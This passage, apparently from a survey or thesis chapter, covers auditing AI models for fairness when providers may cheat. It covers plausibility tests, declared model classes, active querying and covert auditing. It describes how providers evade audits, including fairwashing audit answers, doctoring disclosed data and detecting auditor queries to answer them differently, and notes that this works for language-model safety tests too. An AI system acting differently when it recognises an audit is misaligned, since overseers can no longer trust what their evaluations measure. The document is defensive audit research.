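The provider moves from its honest answers to the plane by the shortest route, which is perpendicular to the plane. The auditor catches it if it lands outside the ball. The plane cuts the ball in a disc of radius √(τ² − δ²), and the provider escapes if its honest answers lie directly above or below that disc. Those starting points fill a cylinder of height 2δ plus a rounded cap at each end. If every point in the ball is equally likely to be the honest model, then

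P(caught) = 1 − (cylinder + 2 × cap) / ball.

With n = 2, the ball is a circle and the result can be checked by hand. If the radius is 1 and the distance to the line of fair answers is 0.9, the "cylinder" is a rectangle 1.8 high and 0.872 wide, with an area of 1.569. The two caps add 0.117, bringing the total to 1.687 of the circle's 3.142. The auditor catches the provider in the rest of the circle, so the probability of detection is 1 − 1.687/3.142, or 0.46.

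For any n, with r = δ/τ, the formula is

P(caught) = 1 − (1/W) × [∫ sinⁿθ dθ + r(1 − r²)^((n−1)/2)].

The integral runs from 0 to arccos r, and W is the same integral from 0 to π/2. Godinot's thesis and the preprint by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues both have a minus sign where this formula has a plus. The minus sign must be an error, because it gives a probability of 1.46 in the circle example. Their proof adds the volumes correctly and changes the sign only in the last step, when it moves both terms inside one bracket.

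The two special cases they discuss are correct either way, because the affected term is zero in both. The auditor never catches the provider if the labels are perfectly fair (δ = 0), and always does if the plane only just touches the ball (δ = τ). But the guarantee at δ = τ is no use in practice. The error has to be strictly below the threshold, so no fair answers are plausible in that case and every provider fails, including honest ones.

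The slip does affect a lower bound on the detection probability, which the preprint, the thesis and a conference poster by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues all give:

P(caught) ≥ (1/W) × r(1 − r²)^((n−1)/2).

For the circle, this gives a lower bound of 0.50, but the true value is 0.46, so the bound is wrong. Because the bound is highest when r is about 1/√n, Godinot recommends that the labels come close to parity as the audit set grows. With 400 questions, that means r = 0.05, where the bound is 0.48 but the true probability is 0.20. In the corrected formula, the probability of detection always rises with r, so an auditor who followed this advice would weaken her own test.

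| δ/τ | 100 questions | 400 questions | 1,600 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 20% | 74% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The auditor can raise δ by choosing cases in which the labels differ more between the groups. But her audit set would then no longer represent the provider's users, which would bias her estimates of the gap and the error.

### Why the formula is too optimistic

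For the lender, δ/τ is 0.8/7.7, or about 0.10, and the formula gives the auditor a 77% chance of catching it. If she quadruples the audit set and everything else stays in proportion, the chance rises above 99%. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that an auditor can always calculate her chance of detection in advance. But she should not trust the calculated chance, because it depends on the assumption that all plausible answers are equally likely.

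They make this assumption because the auditor doesn't know how honest models are distributed. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. In 400 dimensions, 98% lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. Under the formula, a typical honest lender therefore makes 59 or 60 mistakes when the limit is 60, so the slightest change pushes it over.

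The lender in the example starts at a squared distance of 48 from the labels. Moving to the plane adds at most δ², or 0.64, for a total of at most 48.64. That is well under 60, so the auditor would never catch this lender, however confident the formula makes her.

The formula also assumes that a lender can change its answers by fractions. The shortest route to the plane lowers every answer in group A by 0.075 and raises every answer in group B by 0.075. In a real audit, the lender can only answer yes or no, so it has to change whole answers. This introduces more mistakes than the geometry suggests, which helps the auditor. The formula is useful for showing that unequal labels and a tight threshold help the auditor, but not for estimating her chances in a particular audit.

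### What providers could hide in experiments

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also measured concealable unfairness, the largest demographic parity gap that a provider can hide without being flagged as dishonest. They simulated audits on two public datasets.

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. They trained LeNet, a small neural network for images, to recognise either a smile or high cheekbones, and compared results for men and women.
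- ACSEmployment comes from US census data, in this case for Minnesota in 2018. They trained boosted decision trees and a logistic regression model to predict whether a person has a job, and compared people recorded as "white alone" with everyone else.

To manipulate the answers, they took four published methods for repairing unfair models and applied them only to the audit set. A repair method looks for a fair model that stays as close as possible to the original, which is also what a dishonest provider wants, so in the poster's words, "Any good fairness repair is a good audit manipulation." The two most effective methods were Linear Relaxation and ROC Mitigation. ROC Mitigation changes the decisions the model is least certain about.

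Without a plausibility test, a provider could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which in most cases was all of its unfairness. The researchers then added the test and set a strict threshold, the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for the task. They varied the audit set from 100 to 5,000 questions and recorded how much unfairness the provider could still hide.

| Task | Model | What happened as the audit set grew |
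|---|---|---|
| Smiling | LeNet | The hidden gap shrank to zero |
| High cheekbones | LeNet | The provider could still hide part of its gap |
| Employment | Boosted trees | The provider could still hide part of its gap |
| Employment | Logistic regression | The provider could still hide part of its gap |

In three of the four cases, even 5,000 labelled questions did not rule out manipulation, although the formula would predict near-certain detection for most audits of that size. Godinot suspects the labels explain the difference. Annotators agree on what a smile is but not on how high a cheekbone must be to count as high. He makes the same point about income, which can vary a lot between people who look alike on paper. It also applies to employment, the task in the experiment.

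This explanation fits the results, but they cover only four combinations of task and model, only one of which counts as easy. The experiments did not vary label noise alone, so they do not prove that it was the cause.

### How much room a threshold leaves

Simple arithmetic shows why more questions don't solve the problem. Each correct answer that the provider alters adds a mistake, but each wrong answer that it alters removes one. Suppose that a share c of the altered answers agreed with the labels beforehand. Altering m answers then adds m(2c − 1) mistakes. For the lender, which has to alter 20 answers and must stay below 60 mistakes, the result depends heavily on which answers it picks:

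| Share of altered answers that were correct | Mistakes added | Total mistakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 68 | Fails |
| 75% | 10 | 58 | Passes |
| 55% | 2 | 50 | Passes |

The lender doesn't know the labels, but it knows how confident its model is. If 55 in 100 applicants in a group repay, the best decision is to approve them all, which is right 55% of the time. Refusing them is right 45% of the time, so switching 20 approvals to refusals adds only about 2 mistakes. The provider has many such cases to choose from when outcomes are hard to predict or labellers disagree, but few when the task is to detect smiles.

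With two groups of equal size, the gap that a provider can hide is about

2 × (threshold − honest error) / (2c − 1),

as long as c is above one half and it has enough suitable answers to alter. The number of questions doesn't appear in this expression. A larger audit set lets the auditor measure the error more precisely, but it doesn't change the distance between the honest error and the threshold, or the number of close decisions per hundred.

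That distance exists because honest providers differ in accuracy. In the experiments, honest models got roughly 10% to 20% of answers wrong, depending on the dataset and the model. If honest lenders varied that much on one task, an auditor who wanted to accuse none of them would need an error threshold of just over 20%. The most accurate providers would then have the most room to cheat. A lender with a 10% error rate could hide a gap of 0.20 even if every answer it altered had been correct.

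The auditor can detect smaller manipulations by checking the error in each group separately. If the lender alters 20 correct answers in group A, the error in that group rises by 10 percentage points, while the error over all 400 answers rises by only 5. With labels she can also measure equalised odds, which is harder to fake than demographic parity. Godinot warns, though, that if a method can repair a model's unfairness on some measure, a provider can also use it to manipulate that measure.

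### When an honest provider fails

A strict threshold leaves the provider less room to manipulate but leads the auditor to accuse honest providers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues rule out such false accusations by assuming that the honest model is plausible. Under the threshold in their experiments, however, an honest provider whose model was slightly less accurate than the best one would fail. They suggest that an auditor could instead train a range of models on the task and use those models' results to set the threshold, but they leave the details to later work.

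An honest provider can also fail an audit because of an unlucky sample of cases, though a larger audit set makes this less likely. If a lender's true error rate is 14% and the threshold is 15%, it has about a 30% chance of failing on 400 random cases and about a 2% chance on 5,000.

Fairness repairs are harder to judge. A lender that repairs its model for every applicant gives the auditor the same answers as a dishonest lender that applies the same repair only to the audit set, so no test of the answers alone can tell them apart. If the labels are unequal across groups, the repair reduces accuracy, and a strict auditor will accuse an honest lender for doing what the law required. A failed plausibility test should therefore lead to a closer look, for example at the answers real applicants received, before any penalty.

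### When the provider supplies the data

An auditor with too few labels of her own could ask for the provider's training data and use it to build reference models. *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), by Tan and colleagues, offers a template. According to Godinot, they trained one model on a public dataset and another to imitate the audited model's answers, then compared the two to find out which features affect those answers. If we view this method as an audit with a prior, the plausible models are those that resemble the one trained on public data.

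If the provider discloses its training data, the auditor could train several models of different kinds on it and measure how often they disagree with one another. If the provider's answers disagree with all of them much more often than that, she has grounds for suspicion. Because her models and the provider's would learn from the same records, differences in data would no longer explain the disagreement, and she could set a tighter threshold.

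But the provider knows the data it disclosed, so it can train similar reference models itself and choose fair answers close to theirs, as the theorem on public priors predicts. The auditor can keep her choice of training methods secret, but models trained on the same data often give similar answers, so this may not protect her much.

The provider can also manipulate the data, as Fukuchi and colleagues showed in 2020. Suppose a lender has files on 1,000 past applicants from each of two groups, and approved 600 from group A and 450 from group B. When asked for a sample of 400, it releases 105 approvals and 95 refusals from group A, and 95 approvals and 105 refusals from group B. The gap in approval rates is then 0.05 in the sample, compared with 0.15 in the full set. Because the lender has several times as many files as it needs, it can choose a sample whose mix of ages and incomes matches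 that of all 2,000 applicants.

A common check is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of values below each point in two datasets and finds the largest difference. Godinot cites proofs that a provider can easily construct a sample that passes this test and meets the fairness requirement.

Doctored data do further damage when the auditor uses them to judge which answers are plausible. If the disclosed decisions are nearly equal between the groups, reference models trained on them will be nearly fair too, and fair answers will look normal. In the geometric picture, the provider has moved the centre of the ball onto the plane of fair answers, where the auditor has no chance of catching it. She can reduce the risk by drawing the sample herself from a file the provider committed to earlier. Labels from a source other than the provider are still much stronger evidence.

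### Where labels come from and what they cost

The best source depends on the task, and each has its own weakness.

- **Recorded outcomes.** A credit register may show who repaid. It can't show whether applicants whom every lender refused would have repaid, so the labels cover mainly people who got a loan from someone.
- **Surveys and official statistics.** The employment labels in the experiments came from census data. Such data are independent of the provider, but if they are public, the provider can look up the answers.
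- **Paid labellers.** They can judge photographs or posts that a platform removed. On disputed cases their disagreement gives the provider room to hide.
- **Users.** They can donate records of their own cases or report bad decisions to a public database.

Godinot favours a larger role for users but lists several difficulties. Whoever runs a database of reports has to filter out fake users, and people differ in how much harm they tolerate before complaining. Donating data may also harm the donor, as in his example of delivery workers whom a platform penalises for sharing their data with journalists.

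An auditor should be wary of collecting reference data through an interface that the provider runs for researchers. Godinot cites a study in which TikTok's interface for researchers left out some videos available on the website and greatly understated how much attention videos received.

The cost of labelling grows with the size of the audit set, because every question needs a label. If three people label each photograph at $1 per label, an audit of 5,000 photographs costs $15,000. If a loan officer who earns $40 an hour spends half an hour on each case, 5,000 cases cost $100,000 with only one opinion per case. The auditor also can't count on reusing the set, since the provider has seen the questions.

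The auditor can save money by combining a few reliable labels with many cheap ones. Godinot points to statistical methods for this called prediction-powered inference. For example, the auditor could have a separate AI model label all 5,000 cases and experts label a random 500. Suppose the provider's error rate on the full set is 14% when measured against the AI model's labels. On the 500 cases, it is 13% by the AI model's labels and 16% by the experts'. She adds the 3-point difference to the 14% and estimates the error rate at 17%. The more closely the cheap labels match the experts', the fewer expert labels she needs. Godinot notes that researchers still have to study how well these methods resist a provider that manipulates its answers.

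### Labels for language models

Godinot expects the method to carry over to text more easily than one might think, because researchers often test language models on questions with a single correct answer, such as those in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. An auditor can count mistakes on such questions just as she does for loans. But MMLU's answers are public, so it fails the secrecy condition, and she would need similar unpublished questions. He leaves the extension to later work, and the experiments included no language models.

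An auditor who measures accuracy on exam questions would also learn little about whether the provider has altered answers to other questions. A provider can change only its model's recommendations about job candidates and leave the exam answers alone. The labels therefore have to cover the behaviour under audit. For a model that recommends candidates for interview, experienced recruiters could judge the same CVs. They would often disagree, so the provider could alter the model's answers on those CVs with little loss of measured accuracy, as it could for high cheekbones.

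For free-text answers, the auditor could list the facts that a correct answer must contain and have people check each answer against the list. She could also put her secret questions to several independent language models and use the range of their scores as her prior. The poster by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mentions pretrained models as one possible source of prior knowledge. Both approaches reduce a text to a score, and the provider can change anything the score doesn't measure.

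Labelled data have a more basic limit in safety tests, where a provider can cheat by giving correct answers. A lender that manipulates a loan audit has to give wrong answers to look fair, and the auditor can look for those errors. When an auditor sends a language model harmful requests, the correct answer is to refuse, so a provider that replaces 20 harmful answers with refusals brings its answers closer to the labels. This is the case of δ = 0, in which labelled data offer no protection. The auditor could treat an unusually good score as suspicious, but she would then be accusing the providers with the safest models. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would help her only against a provider that had switched to a more cautious model for the whole audit, because such a model would probably refuse some of them too.

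## Judging answers against the declared type of model

An auditor who has no labelled data can still check the provider's answers against the type of model it uses. If a lender approves everyone above a certain credit score, it can't approve an applicant who scores 500 and refuse one who scores 600. Each answer therefore determines the decision for many applicants the auditor never asked about, which leaves the lender less room to treat them unfairly after the audit.

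### What the provider can still change

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, built an audit procedure on this idea.

1. The provider declares its hypothesis class, meaning the set of all models it could build with a given type of model, such as decision trees of depth four.
2. The auditor asks questions and records the answers.
3. She works out which models in the class would have given all of those answers.
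4. She finds the largest and smallest demographic parity gaps among these surviving models, and reports the midpoint.

After the audit, the provider may switch to any surviving model. The remaining spread, which is the difference between the largest and smallest gaps among the surviving models, measures how much the provider can still cheat. A gap is positive if the model favours group A and negative if it favours group B, so the spread can be as large as 2. If the spread is at most 2ε, the midpoint between those two extremes is within ε of the true gap whichever surviving model the provider chooses. Yan and Zhang call such an estimate manipulation-proof.

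The guarantee holds for the users' model even if the lender made up its audit answers, provided that this model belongs to the declared class and agrees with those answers. Signed answers are one way to hold the lender to the second condition. The declaration can't reveal whether the answers were honest, because the provider knows the class it declared, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a prior known to the provider gives no protection against invented answers.

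The auditor also needs data on the applicants in each group to calculate the gap that each surviving model would produce. A large file of applicants is enough for this, and it doesn't need to include decisions.

### Three questions about a credit score

Suppose a lender declares that it approves every applicant whose credit score reaches a threshold c, which it keeps secret and which could lie anywhere from 300 to 850. Scores in group A range evenly from 400 to 800, and scores in group B from 300 to 700. The gap then depends on c as follows:

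- If c is below 400, the lender approves everyone in group A, and the gap is (c − 300)/400.
- If c is between 400 and 700, the gap is 0.25, whatever the exact threshold.
- If c is above 700, the lender refuses everyone in group B. The gap is (800 − c)/400, which falls to zero at 800 and stays there.

The auditor wants to know the gap to within 0.05, so she needs a remaining spread of at most 0.10. She starts by asking about an applicant who scores 360.

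| Answers | Threshold | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 360 approved, 340 approved | 300 to 340 | 0 to 0.10 |
| 360 approved, 340 refused | 340 to 360 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| 360 refused, 740 approved | 360 to 740 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| 360 refused, 740 refused, 760 approved | 740 to 760 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| 360 refused, 740 refused, 760 refused | 760 to 850 | 0 to 0.10 |

She never needs more than three questions. In the third row she stops after two, although the threshold could still be anywhere in a range of 380 points. Measuring the gap can therefore take much less effort than discovering the model.

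### Choosing each question after seeing the last answer

The auditor in the example chose her second question after hearing the first answer. Yan and Zhang treat this as a game against an opponent who always gives the least helpful answer that some model in the class could give. If V is the set of surviving models, the number of questions she needs is

Cost(V) = 0 if the remaining spread of V is at most 2ε, and otherwise

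Cost(V) = 1 + min over questions of max over answers of Cost(the models that survive that answer).

In the example the cost is 3. Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish only four ranges of thresholds, and the auditor has to distinguish five.

Choosing questions this way can greatly reduce the number the auditor needs. She can locate a threshold to within 4 points in a range of 500 by repeatedly halving the range, which takes 7 questions, while questions at random scores would take about 250 on average. Yan and Zhang prove that in any finite class the best plan needs at most on the order of ln|H|/ε² questions, where |H| is the number of models in the class. Random questions need roughly that many for the same guarantee, so careful choice needs at most about as many questions as random choice and may need far fewer.

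Linear models are a more realistic case. A linear model adds up weighted features, such as income and age, and approves applicants whose total is high enough. For each feature, the auditor can use binary search to find the value at which the decision flips, holding the other features at their averages. If both groups' features follow a normal distribution that she knows, Yan and Zhang's formulas give about 480 questions for a model with 10 features and an error of at most 0.05. The method works for every linear model, so any other linear model that matched all the answers would have nearly the same gap. But some of the invented applicants would be thousands of standard deviations from the average, and a real lender's system would probably reject them as invalid.

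### Why the best plan is hard to find

To find the best first question, the auditor has to consider every question, both answers to each, every follow-up question, and so on. The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Yan and Zhang link the task to finding the shallowest decision tree that sorts a set of cases, a problem already known to be hard. They prove that no efficient algorithm can even estimate Cost to within a factor of 0.3 ln|H|, unless a widely held belief about hard computational problems is false.

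They therefore offer a practical substitute:

1. The auditor picks a model from the class that fits all the answers so far, as a guess.
2. She looks for two models that agree with the guess on her planned questions but have very different gaps.
3. If their gaps differ by more than 2ε, she adds questions on which at least one of them disagrees with the guess, and searches again.
4. When she finds no such pair, she puts the planned questions to the provider. If the guess predicted every answer, she is done. Otherwise she makes a new guess.

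If the auditor has a good method for guessing, the number of questions she asks exceeds the minimum possible by factors that grow only with the logarithms of the number of models and the number of possible inputs. But she has to train new models at each step, which is quick for a small linear model and takes a lot of computation for a large network.

Yan and Zhang tested the method on logistic regression models, a type of linear model, with 20 to 120 questions. They used two public datasets, one on students' exam results and one (COMPAS) on reoffending. However many questions were used, their method left a smaller spread than random questions or a standard method for learning a model from few examples. Neither of the two adaptive methods was consistently the best at estimating the current gap.

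### When each answer fixes only itself

Now suppose the lender keeps a table with a separate decision for every applicant, so the auditor learns nothing about one applicant from the decision on another. Yan and Zhang give an example in which the lender refuses everyone in one group and can decide freely about each person in the other. If the second group has 1,000 people, 24 random questions are enough to estimate the current gap to within 0.25 with 90% confidence. For a manipulation-proof estimate of the same precision, the auditor has to ask for the decisions on 500 of them, because the lender can later change its decision on anyone she leaves out.

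Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, turned this into a general theorem. If the class contains a model for every possible list of answers, then

remaining spread = 2 − (audited share of group A) − (audited share of group B).

The provider can approve all the unaudited people in one group and refuse all those in the other, or do the reverse. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, half in each group. If the audit covers both groups equally, checking 400 applicants leaves a spread of 1.92, and checking 1,000 leaves 1.80. The auditor would have to check 9,500 applicants to reduce the spread to 0.10.

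The formula depends only on how many people the auditor asks about in each group, so no method of picking people or adapting questions to earlier answers can beat random questions with the same numbers from each group. She can still gain something by favouring the smaller group. For 1,000 people, of whom 300 are in group A, the formula gives 1.80 after 100 questions spread in proportion, but 1.67 after 100 questions about group A alone.

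The theorem also covers an auditor who doesn't know the model's class, since she has to allow for every possible model. She therefore needs some knowledge of the class to do better than asking random questions, but a declaration that rules out almost no models won't help her.

### Between a threshold and a full table

Most models lie between these extremes. Godinot and colleagues study a table with limited memory, which stores the decisions for m people and refuses everyone else. Suppose the auditor questions 100 of the same 1,000 people. If the table has room for only 100 approvals and uses them all, random questions will find about 10, and the lender can reassign the other 90. The remaining spread is then 90/300 + 90/700, or 0.43. If the auditor could find all 100 approvals, the spread would be zero. With room for 800 approvals, however, the spread is 1.80 for any 100 questions divided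 between the groups in proportion to their size. Choosing questions well therefore helps the auditor less as the table's memory grows.

They also consider models that can match any set of audit answers and still be accurate everywhere else. Researchers have observed this combination, called benign overfitting, in some large models. The lower bound that Godinot and colleagues publish for this case is uninformative when the auditor samples both groups at the same rate, because its main terms cancel out. But their argument supports a better bound. If the groups are equal in size, the auditor has checked a share s of each, and the provider can aim for any split between the groups with an error rate of e on the unaudited cases, the spread is at least

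2(1 − s)(1 − 2e).

With 10% audited and a 5% error rate, that is 1.62. The conclusion therefore still holds, but in this form it is a lower bound and doesn't prove that random questions are exactly as good as the best ones.

### Capacity and manipulability in experiments

The capacity of a hypothesis class is how many different patterns of answers it can fit. Godinot and colleagues measured it by labelling people at random, as if by coin toss, and checking how well the best model in the class could reproduce the labels. The class scores 0 if that model does no better than chance, 0.5 if it matches 75% of the labels, and 1 if it matches them all.

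They tested linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They tried about 500 settings, such as different limits on tree depth, and treated each as a separate class. For each class, they drew 15 random audit sets containing 10% of the data and averaged the remaining spread, which they call manipulability.

| Dataset | People | Capacity | Manipulability |
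|---|---|---|---|
| StudentPerf (exam results) | 395 | Up to 1 for tree-based models | Close to the maximum for the highest capacities, and sometimes substantial even for simple models |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,172 | No higher than 0.2 for any model | Rises with capacity, but less sharply |
| AdultIncome (income) | 22,268 | Up to 1 for tree-based models | Very low for linear models and perceptrons, close to the maximum for the highest capacities |

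Manipulability rose with capacity on all three datasets. The small student dataset shows that the effect of capacity depends on the size of the audit. A 10% sample contains only about 40 students, and even a simple model can fit 40 answers in many ways.

The settings that predicted best on new data mostly had low capacity and manipulability near zero. An honest provider looking only for accuracy will therefore often choose a model that is easy to audit. But a dishonest provider can choose a deeper tree or a larger network instead, usually with little loss of accuracy. Godinot and colleagues found that the most accurate and most manipulable settings in each family differed in accuracy by less than 1%, except for decision trees and linear models on the student dataset.

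This comparison somewhat understates how much accuracy a provider would lose by evading the audit. It uses the most accurate model in the manipulable class, but the largest spreads come from models that approve nearly everyone in one group and hardly anyone in the other. Such a model would make many mistakes, and customers would notice. The experiments show that a provider can choose a class that gives it room to cheat while losing little accuracy, but they don't measure how much accuracy it would lose by using all of that room.

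Given these results, a regulator could restrict providers' choice of model class. If a small model predicts as well as a large one, the provider should have to explain why it needs the large one.

### The worst case and the likely case

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a provider with unlimited capacity can widen the gap after an audit, even if the auditor picks the best possible questions. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the provider would like to reverse, B the number of questions and s_max the size of the larger group. The gap can grow by at least

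(N − B) / s_max,

or by zero if B exceeds N.

Suppose the lender with 10,000 applicants, 5,000 in each group, approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B. To widen the gap, it would approve the 2,000 people it refuses in group A and refuse the 2,250 it approves in group B, so N is 4,250. If the auditor asks all 400 questions about these people, the gap can still grow by 3,850/5,000, or 0.77, from 0.15 to 0.92. If she chooses applicants at random instead, about 170 of the 400 questions would be about these people, and the gap could grow by 0.82, only about 0.05 more than with perfect targeting.

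The auditor usually also wants her sample to reflect the current gap, so she can't fill it with these people alone. Verma and colleagues' formula for a sample with equal numbers from each group gives a possible increase of 0.80 if she accepts an error of 0.05. Even that figure is too favorable to the auditor, because the formula allows samples that show a gap of about the right size in the wrong direction.

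Verma and colleagues found that providers had much less freedom with real models than the theoretical limits allow. They used logistic regression on three datasets and a small neural network on one, and searched for the most biased model that still matched the audit answers. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the search found very little added bias once the audit exceeded about 50 questions. Auditing cases on which the model was nearly undecided worked better than auditing random cases, and the advantage was larger for the neural network. These results are encouraging, but failing to find a very unfair model doesn't prove that none exists, especially for a neural network.

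### Neural networks and language models

Large neural networks can memorise even random labels, so they are nearly as flexible as the full table. A provider that declares "a neural network with ten million parameters" has therefore ruled out very little. The auditor can still estimate the current gap with random questions, but how much the provider can change afterwards will depend on how many questions she asks, not on how well she chooses them.

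An auditor is in a worse position with large language models. The formula for the remaining spread depends on the share of all possible inputs that she has checked, and for free text that share is practically zero. She also couldn't run Yan and Zhang's practical method, because it would require training many copies of the model. None of these experiments included a language model.

A provider could make a narrower declaration, for example that it screens job applications with a fixed, published language model that turns each CV into 4,096 numbers, followed by a linear rule on those numbers. Barring coincidences, such a rule can match any answers to 4,097 questions. After an audit of 1,000 questions, the provider could therefore still decide any other single application either way. The declaration would start to constrain the provider only if the audit were much longer or the list of numbers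 much shorter.

The auditor could also combine the declared class with the labelled data from the previous section. If she counts only models that are accurate on that data and consistent with the answers, she rules out those that reach extreme gaps by making absurd decisions. How much this would reduce the spread for a large network is an open question.

### Updates and trade secrets

Honest providers may also object to the method. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, argue that it nearly freezes the model, because the auditor needs about as many questions as it would take to reconstruct the model, and a provider that must keep all its answers can then hardly change anything, even when a change in its market gives it good reason to. This is a fair criticism of the search method for linear models, but it doesn't apply to every class. In the credit score example,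 the lender in the third row of the table could move its threshold by up to 380 points without breaking any promise.

Ajarra and Basu propose that the provider tell the auditor which type of model it wants to use next. The auditor then identifies models of that type with the same gap as the current model, and the provider can choose among them. The auditor doesn't need to know the current model's type. In tests on the COMPAS and student datasets, they replaced a logistic regression model with a neural network or a random forest, and estimated the gap to within about 0.02 and 0.01 from 1,000 answers. They also prove that the method fails for model types with unlimited capacity. The method allows honest updates but assumes that the provider used its real model to label the sample, so a provider that altered those answers would mislead the auditor.

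The second complaint is that the provider gives away a trade secret if the auditor's questions nearly reveal the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, suggest asking about pairs of applicants, one from each group. The provider reports only the difference between its two decisions, which is 1, 0 or −1. The average difference equals the demographic parity gap, however the auditor forms the pairs. When the answer is 0, she can't tell whether the provider approved both applicants or refused both. A second version of the method tolerates false answers if the chance of one stays below one half at each step. The kind of provider an auditor should worry about most, one that always lies about the same chosen applicants, seems to break that condition.

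### Other assumptions about structure

An auditor can assume less than a full hypothesis class. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) describes a model by its Fourier coefficients. If each applicant has n yes-or-no features, any yes-or-no model is a weighted sum of 2^n patterns, and the coefficients are the weights. Each pattern depends only on whether a particular set of features contains an odd or even number of yeses. When the features are independent and each is yes half the time, the demographic parity gap equals, apart from its sign, the coefficient of the pattern that contains only the protected attribute. The auditor can therefore estimate the gap without learning the rest of the model.

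For group fairness, the number of questions grows with 1/ε², as it does for random sampling. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu prove that their estimate withstands changes to 2^(n−1) coefficients, which is half of them. Exactly half of the coefficients belong to patterns that leave out the protected attribute, and changing those coefficients has no effect on the gap under the simple conditions above. If the result refers to these coefficients, the estimate is protected from harmless changes to the model but not from a provider that changes the coefficient behind the gap.

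### Checking the declaration

The guarantee fails completely if the declaration is false. A lender could declare a threshold rule but use a neural network to decide its users' applications. If the network refuses the auditor's applicant who scores 360 and approves the one who scores 740, the auditor would report a gap of 0.20 and claim that it is accurate to within 0.05. The network could still approve almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other.

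Answers can expose some false declarations about the type of model. Suppose a lender declares that it approves every applicant who scores above a threshold and refuses the rest. If it approves an applicant who scores 620 and refuses one who scores 650, the declaration is false. The two answers can be signed answers to different users, so nobody needs to repeat an audit question. This check works only when the declared class of models has low capacity, because a class that can fit any set of answers is consistent with all of them.

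Like a commitment, the declaration has to cover the whole decision. If a lender truthfully declares a linear model but feeds it scores computed by a large network, the complete system has much higher capacity than the declared class.

A zero-knowledge proof could show what type of model a provider has committed to. In many proof systems the auditor knows the structure of the computation, and only the numbers in it are secret, so a valid proof also confirms the type. But a provider that can do this could also prove that its users' answers came from that model, which is a stronger assurance. The declared class would then be useful mainly for letting the provider update its model without a new audit.

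Without such a proof, someone has to inspect the provider's systems, and Le Merrer and Tredan suggest legal procedures that give access to data on the provider's servers. Because each disclosure helps only if it is true, they advise auditors to rely on as few as possible. Godinot and colleagues conclude from their results that regulators should get more than question-and-answer access to models, or should require providers to produce certificates that auditors can check with little effort.

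## Hiding which questions are the audit

A provider can give the auditor special treatment only if it knows which questions are hers. To hide them, she can try to pass as an ordinary user, or she can show the provider a large pool of questions and use cryptography to conceal which answers she reads.

### Asking as an ordinary user

*On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) compares the covert auditor to a mystery shopper. Many platforms offer regulators and researchers an official interface, or API, through which programs can request data. An auditor who uses it identifies herself to the platform. Before she gets access, she often has to disclose what she intends to test, according to *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). To avoid this, she can ask her questions through ordinary accounts, or write a scraper, a program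 that collects what a website shows its visitors. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 algorithm audits, found that 30 relied on direct scraping, more than on any other method.

Scraping is slow and fragile. The auditor has to build a scraper for each website, make it behave enough like a person to avoid bot detection, and stay within the site's query limits. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) warns that using a platform's undocumented interfaces may breach its terms of service, in which case the auditor could lose access or face legal consequences.

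An auditor's questions can also reveal that she is running an audit. If 400 CVs arrive in one afternoon and differ only in the applicant's name, the provider can guess that it is being tested. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot specially constructed questions and send them to the genuine model while giving other users a different one. It recommends realistic questions that the auditor asks only once. *KBF* (2026) adds that the questions should be easy to replace. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a subtler form of evasion, in which providers mix answers from two models at random to make the evidence less clear.

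A provider can manipulate an audit without recognising every question. Suppose a language model complies with 3% of harmful requests and the limit is 1%. If the provider recognises 70% of the auditor's requests and refuses them all, the auditor will measure a rate of 0.9% and pass the model. Mistaking a user for an auditor does the provider little harm, because the user just gets a more cautious answer.

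Some systems have no ordinary users the auditor can imitate. A lender may look up each applicant's credit record, and an invented applicant has none. A public authority runs its fraud model on its own case files, which outsiders can't submit. In these cases the auditor has to test the system through the provider.

### Checking the official interface against scraped data

An auditor can use scraped data to check the data she gets from the official interface. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that she knows a rule, which they call a proxy, linking the two sources. If the interface should supply the same data as the website in a tidier format, the rule is exact, and any difference is evidence of manipulation. Often the rule is much looser. For example, researchers studying how YouTube withholds advertising income from videos used topics that Reddit had banned or quarantined as a guide to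 what YouTube would consider controversial.

The paper's main theorem is that the auditor can use scraped data to verify every answer from the interface only if she could have done the whole audit with scraped data. She therefore can't verify all the answers from an interface that she needs for information the website doesn't show. But the theorem assumes that she can scrape as much as she likes. In practice, an official interface can still save her a lot of work, and she can check a sample of its answers.

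Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such an audit for a video platform with 1,000 creators. A third of the creators earned 10 cents per view and the rest earned 1 cent. The regulator was testing whether the more popular of two creators earned more at least 80% of the time, and the true figure was 77.6%. The platform could pass by understating the earnings of a fifth of the higher-paid creators in its interface. The regulator could catch this by adding up a creator's earnings from the public video pages and comparing the total with the interface's figure. With a budget of about 200 queries, the regulator used 46% on the audit and the rest on these comparisons. This gave a 10% margin of error and a 96% chance of finding at least one inconsistency.

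The simulation makes the auditor's task easy, because its website shows how much each video earns per view. It also assumes that the platform doesn't manipulate what the scraper sees. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be false, and caution that scraped data might not qualify as legal evidence.

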